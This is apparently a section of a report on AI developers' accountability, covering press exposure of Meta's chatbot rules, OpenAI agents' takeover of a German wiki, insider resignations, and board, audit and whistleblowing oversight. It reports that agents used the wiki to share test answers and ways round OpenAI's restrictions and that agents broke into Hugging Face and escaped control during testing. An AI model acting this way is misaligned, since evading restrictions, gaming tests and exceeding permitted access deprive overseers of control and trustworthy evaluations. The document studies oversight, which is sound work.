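Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent its questions and before the story appeared. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters story, quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, calling the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent, and said Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had asked about.

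It is hard to see how three departments could approve an error of this kind. Meta's staff used the document to build and train the product, although it warned that its standards didn't necessarily describe ideal answers.

Officials reacted quickly:

- The next day, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and demanded drafts of the rules and the names of the people responsible.
- On 25 August, 44 state and territorial attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children.
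- In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

In a letter released by his office, Senator Edward Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. The Reuters story was only part of the reason for this pressure, since parents were also suing chatbot makers that summer. But only someone who knew the document existed could have demanded drafts and names.

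Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the document grim but thought such rules were some of the best available descriptions of how these systems should behave. He understood why Meta had kept it confidential but wished AI companies were more open about these decisions. A company that expects to publish its rules about children will probably read them more carefully before approving them.

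### The German website

OpenAI had a different problem a year later. Its agents had misbehaved on a site where anyone could read what they wrote, and the company hadn't told the public.

The site was DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents when they found thousands of messages on the wiki. The agents had used it to share answers to test questions and ways round OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers gave their report to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. Geo News carried it as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

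Riley (2026), in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, gives the dates that the researchers reconstructed.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent first succeeds in writing to the wiki |
| June | A moderator notices and begins deleting pages; agents make backup pages |
| 21 June | Someone on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco starts browsing the site as a person would |
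| 22 June | The agents' editing stops |
| 4 September | Reuters publishes the story |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the "wiki incident" |

These dates suggest that someone at OpenAI found the activity in June and stopped it, 75 days before the story, but they don't show that executives knew then. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before publication and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted investigating such activity more widely. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

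Before publication, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company couldn't respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. That was a fair complaint about the report, but OpenAI could have used its own records to say whether its agents had posted on the site.

OpenAI explained the next day that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be discussed in research publications. It said the Hugging Face break-in had gone through the ordinary process for security incidents because it had affected the security of two companies, while the wiki had looked like another example of behaviour already described in OpenAI's research. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

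OpenAI's explanation has some merit. Posting on a site that anyone can edit is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that it doesn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories. But the explanation covers which department handled the case, not why OpenAI stayed silent after July, when people were asking whether the Hugging Face incident was isolated. OpenAI didn't immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to Geo News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behavior* (2026).

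After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026). A news agency and two researchers using a search engine later found out more than the congressmen had.

OpenAI and the European Commission responded to the story within days. OpenAI promised its framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, which it published later that month. According to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), the Commission said it was "looking into" the incident, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "We have seen many losses of control recently". Before the end of September, the *New York Times* had reported on OpenAI agents' activity on an Australian health site and on American government websites.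 Koch quotes Altman's reply to complaints about the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

### Insiders who resign and speak out

Four days after the wiki story, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said they cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

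Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

Dozens of members of Congress then called for action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a pause on advanced AI, but Solender found no sign that the House's Republican leaders saw the matter as pressing. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. Even so, Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that the reaction was broader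 than after earlier warnings from staff and drew in lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI. New York's council speaker asked Coxon to testify at the October hearing. She was also sponsoring a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties their reports bring in.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. His departure became public in early October, and he explained his reasons in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his main charge, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable, and that they become more dangerous as models become more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's failure to keep its agents under control during testing. But he described his former colleagues as clever people who try to make good choices.

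OpenAI had moved closer to Robinson's position a few days earlier, when it proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation, like that used in nuclear power, before continuing frontier training. So the two sides may disagree less about what good practice is than about whether OpenAI can be trusted to follow it while competing.

Coxon and Robinson mainly criticised the direction of a company or an industry, and nobody can check a claim like "they are gambling with our lives" against a log. The two employees in the *New York Times* report had warned that tests were poorly monitored, which somebody could have checked in an afternoon.

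A general warning is still evidence of what well-informed people believe. Coxon gave up his equity after four months at Anthropic, which is a good reason to think he is sincere. But it is weak evidence that he is right, and four months isn't long to learn how a company makes decisions. Hubinger's agreement is probably stronger evidence, since he leads the relevant work and had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

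The two kinds of claim also need different answers. If an insider says a particular test ran without monitoring, the company should check and publish what it finds. If he says the company has no plan for controlling much more capable models, it should publish the plan or admit that it doesn't have one. In either case, a person worried enough to resign may well know of a specific failure that nobody has fixed, so someone should ask departing employees about this and put their answers in the log of safety reports.

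### How often the press finds wrongdoing

In the best-known count, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 230 corporate frauds, all at companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed the most. The media exposed 14%, more than twice the share of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Dyck and colleagues also looked at motives. Most people who exposed a fraud gained little reputation from it, but journalists who broke a large case did. This probably carries over to AI. A reporter can make her name with a story about OpenAI or Meta, but hardly with one about a small, unknown developer, even if its model is just as dangerous.

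Gregory Miller, an accounting researcher, found a similar bias in 2006. Reporters favoured accounting frauds that would interest many readers and were cheap to investigate. The press had identified the problem early in 75 of the 263 frauds he studied, or 29%. Some articles repeated what analysts, auditors or lawsuits had already alleged, and only those based on a reporter's own work gave investors new information.

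There is also some evidence that the press deters wrongdoing. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter compared American business sites before and after a local newspaper closed, and found that violations of federal rules rose by about 1% and penalties by about 15%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious, though penalties are a rough measure of harm.

The 14% figure is a weak guide to the share of AI safety failures that reporters will find. It covers only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how many never did. Fraud at a listed company also leaves traces in published accounts, which outsiders can compare with those of competitors, while evidence of a failed safeguard is usually in private logs. The wiki was unusual because the agents had left their messages on a public site.

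The percentages also understate how much the categories overlap. Reuters got Meta's rules from a leaked document, presumably supplied by somebody with access. The wiki story depended on outside researchers, who found the messages, and on insiders, who told Reuters what OpenAI had known. If employees stop talking, reporters will find less. I would therefore treat the press as a second way for staff knowledge to come out, rather than an independent check on the company.

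### Selective leaks, mistakes and unnamed sources

Companies have good reasons to be wary of reporters. A reporter's source chooses which documents to hand over, and may have lost an argument or want a rival's job. If managers rejected two warnings and acted on 30, a source could leak only the two rejections, and the story could be accurate but misleading. The company can correct this by publishing the other 30 warnings with names removed. If it won't release anything, as Meta wouldn't release its revised rules, readers see only what the source chose.

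Reporters also make technical mistakes, and details shift as one outlet summarises another. In the wiki case, AFP wrote of thousands of agents, but the researchers had counted more than 3,700 user names, and one agent can use several. Nolan wrote that the agents used the site for roughly two months, but Riley's dates suggest about four weeks. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that some of the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. None of this changes the main finding that OpenAI's agents had taken over somebody else's website and the company had kept quiet about it. A company should correct such details, but it shouldn't use them to avoid responding to the main finding.

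Readers can't question unnamed sources, so it matters a lot whether several sources know something independently. Take an invented example in which a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that executives buried an incident. An insider would tell a reporter so 60% of the time if they did, and 10% of the time if they didn't, through a grudge or a misunderstanding. One such source raises the chance to 60%. A second who saw it independently raises it to 90%, but a second who only heard it from the first adds nothing. Reporters can help by saying how each source knows, which a phrase like "four people familiar with the matter" leaves out.

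A story can also help attackers, for example by describing a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, though nothing in Meta's rules on children would have helped them. Many reporters will hold back such a detail if the company explains the danger and says when it will finish the fix. They are less likely to agree if the company claims that the whole story is a security risk.

### Answering a reporter

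Take the invented cybersecurity test again. The head of security has held it for four days so that engineers can add monitoring. At 10 a.m. on Thursday a reporter sends the company four claims and asks for a reply by 5 p.m.

| Claim | What the file shows | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company planned a hacking test without monitoring | True | "Yes. An employee noticed, and we postponed the test." |
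| The test went ahead anyway | False | "No." Attach the dated decision, with names removed |
| The test machines can reach the internet | True until Monday | Confirm it, and ask the reporter to leave out the technical details until then |
| Earlier tests had the same fault | Nobody has checked | "We don't know. We'll check and tell you by next Friday." |

The press officer can get most of this from the case handler in compliance, who already has the file. If she needs to ask the test lead, she should ask about the test and not about the person who filed the safety report. Someone with technical knowledge should read the reply before it goes out, because a press officer can easily turn "we have found no other cases" into "there were no other cases". Whoever approves a denial should record what they checked.

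A company's denial is more convincing when documents support it. OpenAI flatly denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. A dated note showing what investigators had asked to examine, and who had agreed, would have let readers judge the denial. If there are legal reasons not to publish such a note, the company can show it to its board or an outside evaluator and say that it has done so.

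Companies should leave a journalist's source alone, even though most will want to know who talked. Hewlett-Packard's search for a source did far more damage than the leak itself. In 2006, after a leak about its strategy, investigators working for the company obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. The chair resigned, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle with California.

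At an AI developer, every other employee would also learn from a search that reporting a concern is risky. If someone has passed on passwords, customers' data or model weights, the security team should investigate that loss, under the same limits on searching phones as in any other leak inquiry. It shouldn't look for whoever told a reporter that a test had no monitoring. A company can also make such leaks less likely by disclosing problems first. OpenAI had weeks to tell the public about the wiki, and if it had done so, Reuters would have had much less to report.

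**The company should treat a reporter's claim as a safety report.** The case handler should log it the day it arrives, follow the same steps as if an employee had filed it, and search the log for earlier reports of the same fault. If an employee had already reported the fault and nobody acted, the company has a second failure to investigate and owes that employee an answer.

The reporter's e-mail may also trigger a legal deadline. If she sends convincing evidence on a Thursday that the company's model caused a serious cybersecurity breach, the company could have to report the breach by the following Tuesday under the EU code's five-day limit, whether or not the story has appeared.

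<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: these points come from general knowledge and need a source check: the Hawley inquiry, the attorneys general's letter and the FTC orders of 2025; the $750 million threshold and the finding on journalists' reputations in Dyck, Morse and Zingales; Miller (2006); Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022); California's shield law; and the Hewlett-Packard case. No page gave an official Anthropic reply to Coxon or an OpenAI reply to Robinson. -->

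## Boards, audits and ratings: checking that the system works

Directors may first learn from a newspaper that staff had been warning about a fault for months, because management either settled the matter without telling the board or gave it one line in a long report. To know whether safety reports get a fair hearing, a board needs some information that hasn't passed through the managers it oversees.

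### A safety committee with its own access to staff

A safety committee of non-executive directors can check management's summaries by reading the files and talking to staff. Each quarter it could read a few closed cases in full, including some that management rejected, and meet several people who run tests or answer alarms at night, with no managers present. The committee should choose both the cases and the people at random. If managers chose the people, they would probably send their most contented staff, and if staff had to ask for a meeting, colleagues might wonder about those who did.

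Managers can fairly object that a director who hears only from a worried tester gets one side of a technical argument. The committee should therefore put the concern to management, without naming who raised it, before it acts. It also needs money to hire its own technical adviser, since otherwise it will have to rely on management's judgment of the technical questions.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

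OpenAI (2024) set up its safety committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the directors leading it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, the board made the committee independent. It no longer included Altman, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave the committee the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

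Fortune (2025) quotes Kolter saying that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". That includes chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as those that help to make weapons. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that the committee can halt releases. Under the same agreements, Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and may observe meetings of the company's board.

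A committee like this needs someone who is hard to reassure. Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

The committee's main weakness is that it relies on OpenAI for information. Company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases, and OpenAI's compliance team decides which staff concerns to pass on. Briefings about releases might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because most of them ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

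It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a launch without the full board. According to Fortune, it can, but OpenAI's wording could mean that the full board has to agree, which would matter if the launch were two days away. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever used this power, because Kolter declined to say in 2025, citing confidentiality. OpenAI could publish the number of launches the committee delays each year without naming the models.

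Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, partly to this committee. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". The committee could check this by asking the remaining safety staff in private whether they have stopped raising concerns or talking to outside experts.

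### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's directors hear about every report of a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chose some of these directors. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

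The Trust can't stop a launch directly. It can elect directors who would, but replacing directors takes far longer than releasing a model. Its strength is that a chief executive who ignored the board's safety concerns would answer to directors whom investors didn't choose.

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason was that the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. But trustees who know that shareholders can overrule them may hesitate to use their power when doing so would hurt shareholders most. Anthropic filed to go public in November 2026, so anyone relying on the Trust should check the prospectus for its current powers and the size of that supermajority.

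Other developers have told the public less about who can block a deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, rated nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment, and it could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

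### Internal audit

Directors meet a few times a year and can't inspect hundreds of tests themselves, so an internal audit team can do it for them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines such a team as one that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works.

In the invented case of the unmonitored cybersecurity test, the test lead is responsible for safety, and compliance advises and challenges him. Internal audit would check whether both were doing their jobs. Auditors call this division of work the Three Lines Model, and banks commonly use it.

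If the company runs 200 cybersecurity tests a year and 20 of them have no monitoring, an auditor who inspects 30 at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one unmonitored test. In the original case, the company found out only because a tester happened to look at the settings.

Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, so that their reports could reach the board without going through management. He admits that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Boards can reduce the risk of capture by appointing the head of audit and setting that person's pay themselves. Finding auditors with enough expertise is harder, because the people who best understand a deception test usually work in the teams that an auditor would inspect. A company could lend researchers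 to the audit team for six months, as long as they don't review their own projects.

By 2025, few developers had committed to involving internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 companies it studied a score of zero on this criterion.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor has less to fear from the chief executive than an employee does, but still depends on the company for access and usually wants to be hired again. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work from a secure environment on its premises to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

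Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The pilot is still better than inviting investigators in for six days after an incident. Its value depends largely on whether the assessors can choose what to examine and go to the board's safety committee when managers refuse.

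Most outside evaluations so far have tested models rather than companies. A model test can show that an agent is good at hacking, but not whether anyone was monitoring the agent or whether a manager dismissed a warning about it. The terms of these evaluations also favour the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that payment never depends on their conclusions.

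The board's committee should hire the auditor itself and receive the full report before management can edit it. The company could then remove security details from the public version. Companies that signed the White House accord have promised that their boards will review audit results. Those reviews would be much more useful if the directors saw the unedited report.

### Measures worth tracking

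Between audits, a board can follow a few numbers, if it knows how each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports per 100 staff | Whether people use the channel | A low number can mean safety or fear |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | Whether people trust the company with their names | It also rises when more staff learn about the anonymous line |
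| Time to first reply and to closure | Whether anyone is dealing with reports | An average hides the slowest cases, and handlers can close cases too early |
| Share substantiated, meaning that investigators confirmed the facts | Whether reports are accurate and investigations thorough | A very high share may mean that staff wait until they have proof |
| Changes made because of a report | Whether reporting achieves anything | Correcting a typing error counts as much as delaying a launch |
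| Reporters' pay, ratings and departures over the next year | Whether the company punishes people | The numbers are small, and anonymous reporters are missing |

The board should also ask how many safety reports got an answer before the launch or test they concerned, since a reply that takes ten days may seem prompt but is too late if the model came out on day three.

When a company receives few safety reports, the yearly total can change a lot by chance. If it receives 30 reports one year and 20 the next, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in ten. Directors should ask why the number fell before they congratulate or blame anyone.

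### Why few reports may mean fear

Take two invented companies, each with 1,000 staff.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who notice a safety problem in a year | 40 | 100 |
| Share of them who report it | 75% | 10% |
| Reports | 30 | 10 |
| Reports per 100 staff | 3 | 1 |
| Problems nobody reports | 10 | 90 |

This example assumes, for simplicity, that each person notices a different problem. B has two and a half times as many problems as A, and its managers don't know about 90 of them. But a director who sees only the number of reports would think B was three times as safe as A.

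The number of reports is the number of problems staff notice multiplied by the share they report. To estimate how many problems staff noticed, a board needs a separate estimate of that share. It can take problems found another way, such as through an audit, and ask staff in confidence whether they had noticed them earlier and whether they had reported them. If staff at B had noticed 20 such problems and reported two, the share is 10%. Dividing ten reports by 10% gives an estimate of 100 noticed problems.

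That estimate is very rough because it is based on only 20 cases. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, which would put the total between about 30 and 800. Staff may also be more willing to report the kinds of problem that auditors find. But even the low end is three times the number of reports the managers received.

### Stubben and Welch's study

The best-known evidence that more reports can be a good sign comes from a 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies from NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's anonymous line. They compared how heavily companies used their reporting systems, allowing for size and other differences, and then looked at how those companies fared in later years.

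According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits and paid smaller amounts. In an earlier version of the study behind this claim, companies that used their reporting system one standard deviation more had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

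One explanation is that managers heard about problems early and fixed them before anyone sued. But this wasn't a randomized experiment. Honest, competent managers may both encourage staff to speak and break fewer laws, in which case the reports themselves might prevent nothing. Companies with more wrongdoing also have more to report and more to be sued over, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting.

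All the companies in the study were NAVEX customers, and most of what staff report through internal reporting systems concerns colleagues' conduct, accounting or company rules. The study can't show that more reports about an AI model would prevent an incident, but it does give directors a good reason not to reward managers for reducing the number of reports.

### What outside ratings found

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Separately, its staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. In its table, AIWI rates six of the same companies only on how much they publish.

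| | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Policy public, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | No |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | No |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | Not rated |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | Not rated |
| Z.ai | F | 0 | Not rated |

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for having an outsider certify them, and for watching for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. So the companies have done the most to write rules and the least to check whether they work.

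The differences among the top three mean little, because they depend on how the raters read a few clauses. OpenAI got zero for two-way anonymous messages, although its Integrity Line offers them. Full marks for that item would raise its score to 5.6. It got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines cover misconduct, not AI safety concerns. Zeros for those two items would cut its original score to 4.6.

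AIWI and the institute also disagree about whether Anthropic has a public policy. The institute says it does. AIWI's table may be out of date, or AIWI may not count a policy that covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI found that none of the six companies publishes results, such as the number of reports and what became of them. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

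The institute's survey relies on companies' own answers. Five of the nine returned it in 2026, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. The institute asked whether a company's policy protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most protective answer, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

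AI developers have made some progress since late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its policy. OpenAI's answers to the institute's survey listed no deadlines for handling reports. The ratings may have helped, but California's SB 53 took effect in the same period and also required changes.

Many of the insiders AIWI asked didn't know or understand their company's procedures. One expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and a former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't state how many people answered, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, so the answers can't show how common fear of such consequences is. They are still a reason for a company to survey its own staff.

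*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 companies' safety frameworks, not their reporting policies, on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably without new science. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% compared with 75% for the best practices combined.

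### Conduct that documents don't reveal

A company can score well for a promise and then break it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba on whistleblowing didn't match their policies. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits. But it also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta argues that she had signed an agreement not to disparage it.

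The index lists no known retaliation cases at Anthropic, but it lists none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral either. A clean record may mean that staff can speak safely, that they are too frightened to speak, or that nobody has looked for cases. The index also closed before the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, so its grades don't reflect either.

Raters may not know whether the people named in a framework still do the work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Raters would give the Preparedness Framework the same score either way. An internal auditor could find out for the board in a day by checking who was on the team before and after, and which assessments they had finished.

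Boards can test how the company handles safety reports by having an outside auditor file two or three invented ones a year. Apart from the auditor, only the committee's chair and someone able to call off the exercise would know the reports were invented. The auditor would see how long a reply took, whether it dealt with the substance, and whether anyone tried to find out who had written the report. Each exercise would waste a few hours of the case handlers' time. The board should tell staff in advance that such exercises happen.

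An anonymous staff survey would cover more people. The Future of Life Institute's standard is that at least 70% of staff should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. The board should see the results by department, because an average can hide low scores among the people who matter most. If 40% of 50 testers agree and 75% of the other 950 staff do, the company passes with 73%, even though most of its testers didn't agree.

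<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: no page was supplied for Stubben and Welch's paper (only AIWI's one-sentence summary), the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, or the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. The study's design, the NAVEX data and the 7% and 20% figures, the Trust's terms, and Kolter's refusal to say whether the committee had halted a release come from general knowledge and need a source check. The Trust's terms are those of 2023; its powers as of December 2026 should be checked against Anthropic's prospectus. The recalculated scores for OpenAI are my own arithmetic from the index's item scores. -->
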